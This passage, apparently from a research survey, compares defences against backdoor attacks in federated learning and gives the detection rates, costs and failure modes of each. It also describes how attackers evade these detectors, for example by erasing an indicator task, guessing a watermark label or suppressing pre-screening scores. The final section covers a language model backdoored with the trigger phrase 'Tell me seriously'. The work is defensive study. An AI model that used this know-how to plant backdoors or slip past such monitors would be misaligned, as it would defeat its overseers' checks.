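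This avoids assuming that honest clients are always in the majority. In the experiments, 45 of 100 clients were malicious and the server sampled ten per round, so attackers would outnumber honest clients in about a quarter of the rounds. With AGSD, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 2% and 9% for four attacks on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, it was at most 8%, and at most 2% when the server used CIFAR-10 images instead of traffic signs.

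AGSD ranks clients rather than labels, but a server could also record which label a suspicious model assigns to each altered image. If the model classifies 40 out of 50 as "yield", then "yield" belongs in the candidate set.

The defence works poorly when clients have very different data. In the next table, the degree of unevenness is the fraction of a class's traffic sign images that goes to one group of clients.

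| Unevenness | Accuracy, traffic-sign images on server | ASR | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 images on server | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 0% | 88% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 2% | 54% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

A low attack success rate means little when the model can hardly recognise anything. At 0.7, a model trained without a defence had an accuracy of 91%, so the defence caused the collapse in accuracy. Ali and colleagues attribute the collapse to malicious updates that got past the defence every few rounds and made training unstable.

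### Reading a trigger from gradients

In *DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024), the server computes the input gradient of every client's model for every label. This gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel would push the prediction towards a given label. In a backdoored model, the gradient for the target label tends to be large where the trigger would be.

The server needs between 10 and 1,000 clean images that cover all labels. For each combination of client and label, it averages the gradients over these images, which weakens features that appear in only one of them. It keeps the pixels where the average gradient is strongest, inserts the resulting pattern into the images, and repeats the calculation to refine it. With ten clients and ten labels, the server produces 100 patterns per round.

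To find the suspicious ones, the server computes each pattern's total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV = Σ ( |x_(i+1, j) − x_(i, j)| + |x_(i, j+1) − x_(i, j)| )

Compact patterns have low total variation. For example, if 16 pixels in a grid of zeros are set to 1 and form a 4-by-4 square away from the edges, only the 16 pixel borders around the square contribute, so the total is 16. If all 16 pixels are isolated, each has four borders and the total is 64. When the total variation of the trigger reconstructed for a label falls below a threshold, the server marks that client's model as suspicious and that label as a possible target.

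This test assumes the trigger is compact. DeTrigger might miss a trigger made of 25 randomly chosen pixels, which would have a high total variation. Shadow learning worked against such a trigger. Even with compact triggers, Lee and colleagues found some honest clients below the threshold and some malicious ones above it, which they attribute to client heterogeneity.

Once the server identifies a malicious model, it can remove only the weights that respond most strongly to the trigger. Lee and colleagues show why this can be worthwhile. They tested ten clients, five of them malicious, and only the malicious clients had images of the digits 7 to 9. Excluding the malicious clients cut the ASR from 50.25% to 2.02%, but it also cut accuracy on those three digits from 90.07% to 37.53%. Shadow learning's candidate models could lose accuracy in the same way, since they train only on clients that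 pass the filter.

### Testing a pattern on other images

Tests based on trigger size or total variation rely on assumptions about what the attacker's trigger looks like. A more direct test is to check whether a pattern found on some images also works on others. A trigger must work on many images to be of much use to the attacker. An ordinary adversarial perturbation depends on the image, so a change that makes the model classify one stop sign as a yield sign may not work on another.

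SmoothInv, described in Sun and Kolter's *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023), constructs a pattern for each label from a single image. Its main test is whether the pattern also works on other images. The label whose pattern does is the likely target, whatever the pattern's size.

DeTrigger uses a similar test to correct the errors of its total-variation threshold. The server adds each suspicious pattern to its clean images and checks whether the model's predictions move to the suspected label. If they don't, the server clears the client. If they do, it tries the same pattern on all the other clients' models, which can expose attackers the threshold missed.

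### A stand-in for the unknown label

A defender sometimes needs a plausible target label before any attack has happened. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) runs the server against simulated attackers before the real training begins, so that it learns by trial and error which combination of defences to use. The server keeps adjusting this choice during the real training. Simulating a backdoor attack requires a target label, but the label a real attacker would choose is unknown.

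It therefore assumes the label that is easiest to reach. The server generates triggered images x̂, computes the model's average loss on them for each possible label c, and takes the label with the lowest loss:

assumed target = the c that minimises the average of ℓ(w, (x̂, c))

If the average loss is 0.4 for "yield", 1.9 for "stop" and 2.6 for "no entry", the simulated attacker targets "yield". The assumed target can change as the model changes.

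The idea is to prepare for a strong attacker, since a defence that stops the easiest attack should also stop harder ones. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the defence could come to depend on features of the label it was trained against. The result also doesn't identify the real attacker's target, since the most harmful label may not be the easiest to reach. Li and colleagues use the substitute label only to train the defence, which is safer than using it to filter clients.

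### How reliable trigger inversion is

The largest set of tests comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, reports that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. It calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger.

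The teams' results varied considerably. The next table shows the AUC in three rounds on image classifiers. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Round | Purdue | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
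| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

Some of the best results for trigger inversion in the final report come from methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. For example, SRI scored 1.00 in two rounds on game-playing agents, but Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the method it used doesn't explicitly perform trigger inversion. The results on image classifiers are better evidence for the methods in this section.

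The detectors had to decide whether a model was backdoored, not name the target label. A detector could correctly report a backdoor after finding a small trigger for the wrong label. Shadow learning would then train the candidate model for that wrong label.

Trigger reconstruction can flag the wrong label because clean models also have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. If most yield signs in the training data stand in front of a hedge, a model may learn to associate hedges with "yield". A small patch of leaves might then change the prediction to "yield", even though no attacker planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans".

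Ex-Ray is meant to identify these cases by comparing the features that a reconstructed trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Reese and colleagues reported that adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

Reese and colleagues list several other limits of trigger inversion. It assumes that the trigger is consistent and has a small effect on the model's features. It can fail when several triggers lead to the same label or when a trigger resembles ordinary data, and it often needs careful tuning. Source-specific backdoors can also defeat the size test.

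Some of TrojAI's detectors would be harder to use on a federated server than Neural Cleanse. SRI's TopoTrigger, for example, reconstructs several possible triggers and passes their shapes and colours to a second network, which classifies the model as clean or backdoored. That network is trained on many clean and backdoored models, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in their number. To get these models, the server's operator would have to train many of them on simulated clients and attack some.

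## Planting a test task that covers every label

Trigger inversion examines a model after the clients have trained it. In BackdoorIndicator, Li and Dai instead have the server teach the model a harmless extra task, called an indicator task, before sending it out. The server later checks how much of the task survives in each client's update. Honest training tends to erase the task, while training a backdoor tends to preserve the part of it with the same target label. One planted task can cover all labels, so the server doesn't need a separate model or trigger for each candidate label.

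The server also doesn't need images like the clients', because it uses out-of-distribution data, meaning images that don't belong to any class in the main task. For the road-sign model, photographs of animals would work.

### Why one backdoor can preserve another

Li and Dai discovered the effect by planting two backdoors in one CIFAR-10 model, without federated learning. They first trained the model to assign a chosen label to cars in front of striped walls. They then stopped training that backdoor and planted a pixel-pattern backdoor with the same target label. The striped-wall backdoor faded quickly when they continued with clean images alone, but survived much better when they planted the second backdoor.

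They attribute this to triggered images being out of distribution for the target class. A stop sign with a white square doesn't look like any real yield sign, so the backdoor teaches the model to put strange images in the "yield" class. A second backdoor with the same target reinforces that association, even if its trigger is different. Training on clean images doesn't reinforce it and gradually overwrites it.

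Li and Dai caution in a footnote that they observed this for one pair of backdoors and that it may not hold for every combination. They also have no theory of why it happens. The case for the method therefore rests on how well it detects attacks in practice.

### One round of BackdoorIndicator

The server first collects out-of-distribution images and gives each one a random label from the main task, with every label equally likely. A photograph of a whale might get the label "yield". In the CIFAR-10 tests, the server had 800 images from CIFAR-100, or about 80 per label. Each round then goes like this:

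1. The server trains the shared model on the indicator images, with a penalty for moving far from the old weights.
2. It sends the model to the clients, who train on their own data as usual.
3. It tests each returned model on the indicator images and computes a separate accuracy for each assigned label.
4. It takes the highest of these accuracies. If this reaches 95%, the server rejects the update and treats the corresponding label as the attacker's target.
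5. It averages the remaining updates.

If a_y is a client's accuracy on the images with the assigned label y, the number that the server compares with the threshold is

indicator accuracy = max(a_1, a_2, …, a_L)

The server has to test each client's model individually, so the method doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

Steps 1 and 3 also need a correction for batch-normalisation layers, which many image networks contain. These layers rescale the numbers passed between other layers. During training, they use the mean and variance of the current batch of images, and they keep running averages of both for use after training. After a client trains on road signs, these averages suit road signs, so the model may fail on the indicator images even though its weights still contain the task.

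The server therefore stores two sets of averages, one from the main task and one from the indicator task. It restores the main set before sending the model out and the indicator set before testing the returned models. Without this correction, Li and Dai's original experiment seemed to show that the pixel backdoor did almost nothing to preserve the striped-wall backdoor. The correction also protects the main task. When the indicator images came from EMNIST, main task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.0% with the main averages restored and 72.7% without.

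*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a different detector. The server trains each client's model to do worse on ten clean images from the main task, and rejects clients whose error grows unusually fast. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate was 29.00% when the server measured the error with each model's own shifted averages, and 0.83% when it first reset all the models to the same averages. The detector doesn't need to know the target label, and doesn't identify it.

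### An example with one client

In this invented example, the road-sign server has 80 indicator images for each of ten labels, and a client returns a model with these results.

| Assigned label | Correct out of 80 (invented) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 78 | 97.5% |
| Speed limit 80 | 36 | 45.0% |
| Stop | 24 | 30.0% |
| No entry | 20 | 25.0% |
| Roundabout | 16 | 20.0% |
| Speed limit 30 | 12 | 15.0% |
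| Keep right | 8 | 10.0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 8 | 10.0% |
| Speed limit 50 | 4 | 5.0% |
| No parking | 2 | 2.5% |

The highest accuracy is 97.5%, which is above the threshold, so the server rejects the client and records "yield" as the suspected target. The model's accuracy over all 800 images is only 26%. If the server had checked only the overall accuracy, the client would have appeared to have forgotten most of the task.

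Suppose an honest client has many images of stop signs, and its model classifies every unfamiliar image as "stop". This model gets all 80 images with the assigned label "stop" right and the other 720 wrong. Its indicator accuracy for that label is 100%, so the server rejects it and records "stop". The test can't distinguish a model that has retained the planted task from one that assigns every unfamiliar image to one class.

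### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiment used the set-up in which FLAME missed almost every malicious update. There were 100 clients with very uneven data. Ten took part in each round, including one attacker, and the attack lasted 250 rounds.

The vanilla attacker mixes triggered images into its training data. PGD keeps each update short, so clipping has little effect on it. Neurotoxin avoids changing the weights that honest clients change most, and Chameleon is designed to make the backdoor last. The blended trigger is a noise pattern mixed into the whole image, and edge-case triggers are unusual images that occur naturally. The table shows selected results.

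| Attack | First poisoned round | Malicious updates detected | Honest updates rejected | ASR | ASR, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, pixel pattern | 1,200 | 99.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% | 78.3% |
| Vanilla, striped wall | 1,200 | 86.4% | 23.9% | 0.0% | 83.2% |
| Vanilla, blended | 1,200 | 83.9% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 79.5% |
| Vanilla, edge-case | 1,200 | 73.2% | 23.3% | 12.1% | 49.4% |
| PGD, pixel pattern | 1,200 | 94.0% | 18.9% | 12.3% | 71.7% |
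| Neurotoxin, pixel pattern | 1,200 | 90.0% | 20.6% | 5.2% | 80.4% |
| Chameleon, pixel pattern | 1,200 | 81.6% | 19.4% | 18.0% | 80.2% |
| Vanilla, blended | 400 | 63.6% | 37.2% | 29.8% | 46.4% |
| Neurotoxin, blended | 400 | 44.0% | 18.3% | 26.1% | 78.9% |
| Chameleon, striped wall | 400 | 16.8% | 24.6% | 19.6% | 20.6% |

Li and Dai tested 48 combinations of algorithm, trigger and starting round. BackdoorIndicator had a lower ASR than all five rival defences in 45 of them. FoolsGold did better in the other three, where the attack began at round 400.

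Early attacks are harder to detect. Averaged over the 16 combinations of algorithm and trigger, the defence caught 63.6% of malicious updates when the attack began at round 400 and 80.0% when it began at round 1,200. The share of honest updates it rejected fell from 28.8% to 20.8%. Li and Dai attribute this fall to honest updates becoming smaller and more alike as the model converges. This is a little surprising, because smaller updates should also erase less of the indicator task.

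The number of attackers matters much less, since the server tests each model separately. When attackers controlled 60% of the clients in every round, the defence still detected 93.8% of malicious updates and held the ASR to 6.1%.

### False positives

In 38 of the 48 combinations, the server rejected more than 20% of honest updates. The rates ranged from 15.0% to 41.4%. With nine honest clients in a round, a 20% rate means the server rejects about two of their updates.

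On average this did little damage. Main task accuracy was never more than 3.4 percentage points below that of an undefended model, and it was sometimes higher. But clients with unusual data could still be harmed if the server keeps rejecting the same ones, and this might not be visible in the average.

The choice of indicator images affects false positives more than detection. The server rejected 22.4% of honest updates with CIFAR-100 images, 32.3% with EMNIST characters, and 41.3% with random noise, while detection stayed at 90% or above. Increasing the number of CIFAR-100 images from 100 to 200 cut the share of honest updates rejected from 53.2% to 23.5%. Ten training steps per round worked about as well as 200, so the method needs little computation.

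### How far to trust the inferred label

Li and Dai treat the label with the highest accuracy as the attacker's target, but they don't report how often this is correct. They measure detection, false positives, attack success rate and main task accuracy. None of these depends on whether the server identifies the target correctly, because rejecting a malicious update stops it either way.

False positives make a single result unreliable. In the vanilla pixel attack that began at round 1,200, the server flagged the attacker in 99.2% of rounds, but it also flagged an average of 15.0% of the nine honest clients, or about 1.35 per round. Nearly 58% of the flagged clients were therefore honest. The server got a suspected label for each of them too, so picking one flagged client at random would give it a false lead more than half the time, even if the attacker's suspected label was always correct.

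Counting labels over many rounds should work better. Over 50 rounds, the server would flag the attacker about 50 times and honest clients about 67 times. If the honest clients' labels were spread evenly over ten classes, the real target would have about 56 votes and every other label about seven. The count could fail if many clients' models put unfamiliar images into the same class, so that most false alarms pointed to one wrong label. It could also fail if attackers took part only occasionally and so contributed few votes.

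The count could also help a server that uses shadow learning decide which labels to examine first. As with changes in the output layer, a label's absence from the count isn't a reason to exclude it.

### Erasing the indicator task on purpose

An attacker who knows about the defence can try to remove the indicator task before planting a backdoor. Li and Dai simulated an attacker who trained on clean images at a high learning rate, then switched to triggered images at a lower rate. Detection fell to 53.0%, and the attack success rate rose to 39.1%. When the server also clipped long updates, detection recovered to 75.3% and attack success fell to 9.9%.

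A high learning rate alone can have a similar effect. When the clients' data was only mildly uneven and the attacker used a slightly higher learning rate than the honest clients, the server still detected 89.6% of malicious updates, but the few it missed were enough to raise the ASR to 56.2%. When the attacker used a fifth of the honest learning rate, BackdoorIndicator caught every malicious update and the ASR was 9.6%, while FLAME was useless.

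Attackers can use out-of-distribution data as well, as in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025).

### Coward: looking for a watermark that has disappeared

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, attribute the false positives to the fact that neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to some class with high confidence. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with EMNIST characters as the unfamiliar images. Even when the server had not planted the indicator task, the share of characters that some honest clients' models put into one class approached or passed the 95% threshold. Planting the task made this worse. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the labels are random, so two similar characters may get different labels.

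The malicious client's model put the characters into the target class even when the server had planted nothing. BackdoorIndicator may therefore work partly because a backdoored model sends strange images to the target label anyway, and not only because the backdoor preserves an earlier task. The planted task also caused an honest client's most frequently predicted class, which was otherwise stable, to change from round to round. Li and colleagues consider this a defect, but it would help a server that counts labels over many rounds, because false alarms would be less likely to concentrate on one label.

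Coward, their own defence, relies on the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues planted a backdoor with one target label in a CIFAR-10 model and then a second with a different target, the first faded faster than it did under ordinary training. If both results hold generally, backdoors reinforce each other when they share a target and interfere when they don't.

The server uses this as follows:

1. It gives each class of out-of-distribution images a fixed label from the main task. For example, all handwritten 0s might become "stop" and all handwritten 1s "roundabout".
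2. It adds a trigger of its own to a fifth of the images, such as a slight warping, and labels all of these "keep right". This is the watermark.
3. It briefly trains the shared model on both sets and sends it to the clients, with the same correction for batch normalisation as in BackdoorIndicator.
4. It checks how many watermarked images each returned model still classifies as "keep right". If the share is below 5%, it rejects the client.

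High watermark accuracy is now a sign that a client is honest. An honest client whose model is overconfident about unfamiliar images can still pass, as long as the watermark survives. Watermark accuracy stayed above 50% in most honest clients' models but fell almost to zero in the attacker's.

The next table compares the two defences when one of ten clients was malicious and the data were very uneven.

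| Dataset | BackdoorIndicator: detected | Honest rejected | Coward: detected | Honest rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 31.0% | 99.0% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 43.6% | 98.0% | 8.6% |
| EMNIST | 96.0% | 45.6% | 98.0% | 8.3% |

Coward rejected far fewer honest clients than Li and Dai's defence, but the size of the gap is uncertain. On CIFAR-100, Li and Dai never measured a false-positive rate above 23.9% for their defence, while Li and colleagues measured a higher rate for it. Li and colleagues used different images for the planted task, but this doesn't explain the difference, because they still measured 44.6% when they switched to CIFAR-10 images, which Li and Dai had used.

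Coward may miss a backdoor whose target label is the same as the watermark's. If the attacker also chooses "keep right", the watermark's label, the backdoor should preserve the watermark, according to Li and colleagues' account. They tried every watermark label from 1 to 9, but the attacker's target was always 0, so they never tested this case. An attacker who picks one of ten labels at random would match the watermark a tenth of the time.

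Li and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to guess the watermark's label and plants a similar watermark alongside the backdoor. When the attacker changed the guess every round, detection fell from 100% to 62.5%, but the attack success rate (ASR) on the shared model reached only 22.9%. The extra watermark interfered with the attacker's own backdoor. This result doesn't establish what happens when the backdoor itself has the watermark's label. As future work, they suggest having the server change the watermark's label every round. An attacker with a fixed target would then match it only occasionally.

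Coward identifies suspicious clients, not target labels. A server could look for the target label by checking which class a rejected client's model assigns to the watermarked images. In one case that Li and colleagues examined closely, the model assigned nearly all images to the attacker's target class, with or without the watermark. One case isn't enough to show that this check is reliable.

### TrojanDam: hardening the model without detection

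Dai, Li and colleagues, who developed BackdoorIndicator, later showed in *TrojanDam* (2025) that it can fail against long attacks. Their attacker started at round 430 and continued for 600 rounds, compared with 250 in the earlier tests. BackdoorIndicator missed many of the early malicious updates, and the ASR had climbed to about 40% before detection became reliable. Shadow learning is also designed to prevent this gradual leakage.

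TrojanDam counters backdoors without identifying the malicious updates. Honest training barely changes many of a network's weights, so a backdoor can persist in them without being overwritten. In one test, an attacker who avoided the 10% of weights that honest training changes most reached an attack success rate of 66.4% after 80 rounds, more than twice that of an ordinary attacker. The server therefore adds a task of its own that uses the little-changed weights, so that honest clients' updates also affect them and counteract the attacker's.

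In each round, the server does the following:

1. It takes 800 out-of-distribution images, adds fresh random noise and gives them new random labels. Dai and colleagues call these the flood data.
2. It takes another 300 out-of-distribution images and labels them with the current model's own predictions. These stand in for the clients' data, which the server doesn't have.
3. It finds the parts of the network that respond strongly to the flood data but matter little for the stand-in data, up to 15% of the weights.
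4. It trains only those parts on both sets of images and sends the model out.
5. It clips the clients' updates to their average length and averages all of them.

The next table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in some of the CIFAR-10 tests. The source-specific attack is from Tang and colleagues, and PFedBA adjusts its trigger during training. PFedBA ran for only 100 rounds, and the other attacks ran for 600.

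| Attack | No defence except clipping | BackdoorIndicator | TrojanDam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, blended | 79.49% | 46.60% | 10.00% |
| Neurotoxin, striped wall | 64.42% | 51.84% | 14.92% |
| Chameleon, blended | 78.91% | 40.77% | 22.60% |
| Chameleon, edge-case | 51.66% | 12.89% | 20.67% |
| PGD, source-specific | 96.34% | 0.84% | 1.30% |
| PFedBA | 97.47% | 96.57% | 35.97% |

TrojanDam did much better than BackdoorIndicator against most of these attacks, though PFedBA still succeeded on more than a third of triggered images. The source-specific result is notable because such backdoors defeat many other defences, but it wasn't consistent across network sizes. With a larger network, the same attack's ASR was 39.10% under BackdoorIndicator and 8.02% under TrojanDam.

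TrojanDam depends more on the choice of images than BackdoorIndicator does. Against Chameleon's blended backdoor, the ASR was about 23% with flood data from CIFAR-100 but 56% with random noise and 65% with EMNIST characters. Because the flood labels are random, TrojanDam doesn't require the target label, but it doesn't identify it either. An operator who wants the label for shadow learning would need another way to find it.

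The protection also lowers accuracy. Without an attack, Dai and colleagues measured a main task accuracy of 90.18%. Under a Neurotoxin attack, it was 89.02% with 200 flood images and 86.67% with 800. The ASR reached 35% at round 588 with 200 images, but not until round 2,104 with 800. TrojanDam therefore delays the backdoor rather than preventing it, and a system that never stops training would eventually need an additional defense.

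## Estimating and reducing the cost of the search

The amount of work a search takes depends mainly on the number of labels, but methods differ in who does it. In shadow learning, the clients train the extra models and send them over their own connections. In BackdoorIndicator and most forms of trigger inversion, the server does the extra work. Hospitals with their own computers might accept the added load of shadow learning, but phones probably couldn't handle it.

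### What candidate models cost the clients

Shadow learning trains one candidate model per label for R rounds, then continues with a fraction κ of them. Suppose there are L labels, m clients pass each filter, and the remaining models need E more rounds. The number of extra training jobs is then

m · (L · R + ⌈κL⌉ · E)

where a job is one client training one candidate model in one round. For each job, the client downloads the model and uploads its result.

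In the EMNIST search by Wang and colleagues, R was 50, κ was 0.2, and about 28 of the 50 clients in a round would pass each filter. The EMNIST network was small, but they used ResNet-18, a common image network, for their other datasets. One copy of ResNet-18 is about 45 MB, so each job transfers about 90 MB. The next table combines these numbers into an estimate, which nobody has checked by measurement.

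| | 10 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate models in the first 50 rounds | 10 | 1,000 |
| Extra jobs per round | 280 | 28,000 |
| Extra traffic per round | 25 GB | 2.5 TB |
| Extra traffic over 50 rounds | 1.3 TB | 126 TB |
| Candidate models after that | 2 | 200 |
| Extra jobs per round | 56 | 5,600 |
| Extra traffic per round | 5 GB | 504 GB |

The backbone alone needs 50 jobs and 4.5 GB per round. With ten labels, the search therefore raises traffic to between six and seven times the backbone's for 50 rounds, and to roughly twice the backbone's after that. The real figures may be lower, because the server stops training a candidate model once its accuracy levels off.

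A single client may have to transfer much more data than the average client. With ten labels, a client that passes every filter transfers 900 MB in one round on top of the usual 90 MB. With 1,000 labels, the extra transfer is 90 GB, which is too much for a phone.

The finished system also takes up more space. It consists of three models (135 MB) with ten labels, but 201 models (about 9 GB) with 1,000 labels, which matters if the classifier runs on the clients' devices. Each prediction still needs at most two of the models.

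Wang and colleagues report a total computing time of about 1,000 CPU-core hours for all the defences in all their experiments, but not how much of it was spent searching for the label.

### Scoring the labels before training any models

Most of the training in the first 50 rounds may be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues write that each candidate model calculates its own QUE ratio, which suggests that the server needs these models to rank the labels. In their pseudocode, however, the server scores and filters the clients before the candidate model trains, and a footnote says the representations can come from a layer such as the backbone's second-to-last.

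The server could then score all labels for 50 rounds, pick the most suspicious ones, and train candidate models only for those. This is an inference from the pseudocode, and Wang and colleagues tested only the published order.

Scoring takes far less computation and communication than training. A ResNet-18 representation has 512 numbers, or about 2 KB, and a client sends one average representation per label, so a client with images of all ten classes would send about 20 KB per round. A client with 100 images can't have more than 100 labels, so it would send at most 200 KB even if the task had 1,000 labels. The client needs to run each image through the backbone only once, because each image counts towards the average of only one label.

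With ten labels, the server would avoid training eight models for 50 rounds, saving 11,200 jobs and about 1 TB of traffic. With 1,000 labels, it would save 1.1 million jobs and about 100 TB.

The drawback is that the candidate models would start training 50 rounds later. A server that already had candidate models from an earlier training cycle could keep using them in the meantime. The server could also drop labels gradually, for example by starting to train models for the top-ranked half after ten rounds. The ranking would be less reliable then, because an average over ten rounds has more than twice the random error of an average over 50.

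Scoring first still leaves too many labels to search when the label set is very large. With κ at 0.2, the server would keep 200 of 1,000 labels, and a client that passed the filters for all 200 would transfer 18 GB per round. The operator would have to set a much lower κ and accept a higher risk of dropping the target label.

### Why trigger inversion becomes expensive

Trigger inversion requires one search per label if the backdoor is all-source. A source-specific backdoor requires a search for every pair of labels. If the white square turns only stop signs into yield signs, a search for a small change that turns every sign into a yield sign may find nothing unusual. The server has to try "stop" to "yield", "no entry" to "yield" and so on, in both directions:

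- all-source backdoors: L searches
- source-specific backdoors: L · (L − 1) searches

Ten labels make 90 ordered pairs, and 1,000 labels make 999,000. Scanning the models of all n clients separately multiplies the work by n, and repeating the scan every round multiplies it by the number of rounds. FedGame avoids the factor of n by searching only the averaged model. DeTrigger examines every combination of client and label but uses gradients rather than a full search for each.

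Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found that Neural Cleanse took more than 55 hours to check one model for an all-source backdoor, or over three minutes per label. The model was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they had Neural Cleanse search for source-specific backdoors as well, it couldn't finish checking a model with 23 classes, which has 506 pairs of source and target classes, within 15 hours. Reese and colleagues also warn that the computation can make trigger inversion impractical for large-scale or real-time use.

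### Why dropping labels early can fail

Neural Cleanse proposes a shortcut called pre-selection. The defender runs ten optimisation steps for each label, keeps the labels with the smallest triggers, and completes the search only for those. This works if the target label already has one of the smallest triggers by then.

Pre-selection often drops the target label. Shen and colleagues give an example from the TrojAI competition, a model with 14 classes and an all-source backdoor. The ten-minute time limit allowed a full search for only five labels. After ten steps, the target's trigger was still larger than most of the others, so pre-selection dropped the target.

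To see how common this is, Shen and colleagues sampled 100 backdoored models from each of four TrojAI rounds and tracked the ranking of labels as the search continued. After a short initial search of every label, the target had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of the models, rising to about 90% with further searching. In the remaining tenth, roughly, the target never had the smallest trigger, so extra computation would not have identified it.

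Pre-selection correctly classified models as clean or backdoored only 58% of the time on average over the four rounds. About half the models were backdoored, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. But dropping the target label can't explain most of these errors, because the full search did hardly any better. In the first round, Neural Cleanse was 72% accurate with a full search and 71% accurate with pre-selection. In the other three rounds, the averages were 57% and 55%.

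Shen and colleagues attribute the poor results of the full search partly to how thoroughly it optimises triggers for clean labels. The longer it optimises them, the more small triggers it finds that have nothing to do with an attack. A search that spends less time on clean labels can therefore be faster and more accurate.

### K-Arm

Shen and colleagues designed K-Arm to divide the time between labels as the search goes on. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler has to decide which of several slot machines to play without knowing how much each pays. Here each "arm" is a label, or a pair of labels for source-specific backdoors. The search has four stages:

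1. The defender removes unpromising arms with a quick check called pre-screening.
2. It optimises each remaining arm for two short rounds. In a successful round, it finds a smaller trigger that still works on at least 99% of the images.
3. It then optimises one arm per round. It picks an arm at random 30% of the time, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest score.
4. It stops when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time.

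For an all-source backdoor, the score of a label is

(first trigger size − current trigger size) / time spent + β / current trigger size

with β set to 100,000. (Shen and colleagues print the subtraction the other way round, but their explanation makes it clear that faster shrinking should raise the score.)

In an invented example, the trigger for "yield" has shrunk from 6,000 pixels to 3,000 in 20 seconds, and the trigger for "stop" from 1,500 to 1,250 in 25 seconds. The score adds the pixels removed per second to a term that is larger for smaller triggers, so "yield" scores 150 + 33 = 183 and "stop" scores 10 + 80 = 90. K-Arm would continue with "yield" even though its trigger is still larger, whereas pre-selection would choose "stop". Later, when the triggers have almost stopped shrinking, the second term dominates and K-Arm favors the target with the smallest trigger. The random choices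 allow K-Arm to return to a target that started badly.

#### Pre-screening

Pre-screening uses the model's scores on clean images. An attacker who plants an all-source backdoor trains the model on many kinds of signs labelled "yield". The model learns to connect "yield" slightly with the signs themselves as well as with the white square, so "yield" tends to score a little high even on clean images. K-Arm keeps a label if its score is in the top quarter of all labels on at least 65% of the images. For a pair of labels, it uses only images of the source class and requires 90%.

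This check takes a single pass over the images, however many labels there are. On ImageNet, it reduced the number of labels to search from 1,000 to 20 without lowering accuracy. A federated server with clean images could presumably run the same check on its averaged model to decide which labels to examine first.

An attacker can weaken pre-screening by training the model to give the target label a low score on clean images. Shen and colleagues tested this on ten CIFAR-10 models. At a moderate strength, the attack reduced detection from 100% to 70% and accuracy from 80.0% to 71.4%. At a higher strength, detection fell to 40% and accuracy to 65.5%. The operator might notice this loss of accuracy.

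#### Speed and accuracy

The next table shows averages over the second to fourth TrojAI rounds, where the models had up to several dozen classes and the scan covered both kinds of backdoor.

| Method | Accuracy | Time per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | about 9 hours |
| Neural Cleanse with pre-selection | 55% | 58 minutes |
| K-Arm | 79% | 30 minutes |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 78% | 2.3 minutes |
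| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry test | 89% | 4.6 minutes |

On seven ImageNet models with all-source backdoors and seven clean ones, K-Arm with pre-screening classified all 14 correctly, taking 224 seconds per model. For source-specific backdoors, it classified all 13 models correctly only with the symmetry test, and took a little over an hour per model. Neural Cleanse had not finished scanning one of these models after about two weeks.

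Even at 224 seconds per model, scanning one averaged model per round would take about 75 hours over 1,200 rounds. Scanning the models of 50 clients separately would take about three hours per round. A server could save time by scanning only every tenth round, or by starting each search from the triggers it found last time, since the shared model changes little between rounds. The second idea seems reasonable but is untested here.

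### Natural features mistaken for triggers

K-Arm's symmetry test is meant to rule out natural Trojans, which are backdoor-like weaknesses in clean models. Shen and colleagues noticed that when two classes are similar, such as the signs for 30 and 80, a small natural trigger usually works in both directions, whereas a backdoor usually works in only one. For example, a small white square turns a stop sign into a yield sign, but no equally small change does the reverse.

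K-Arm therefore searches both directions and divides the score for "stop" to "yield" by the score for "yield" to "stop". A ratio near 1 suggests that the two classes are similar, and a high ratio suggests a backdoor. This test roughly doubled the time per model but raised accuracy from 78% to 89%. Shen and colleagues use it only for source-specific backdoors, because they found that natural features rarely cause confusion in the all-source case. An attacker might be able to evade the test by choosing two similar classes, such as two speed limits, so that small triggers exist in both directions anyway.

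The same confusion occurs in language models. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and gave it a backdoor that made it answer "positive" whenever a review came with the phrase "Tell me seriously". They then ranked about 30,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". The top of the list included "Effective" and "adept", which naturally sound positive. "Seriously", from the backdoor phrase, came 830th.

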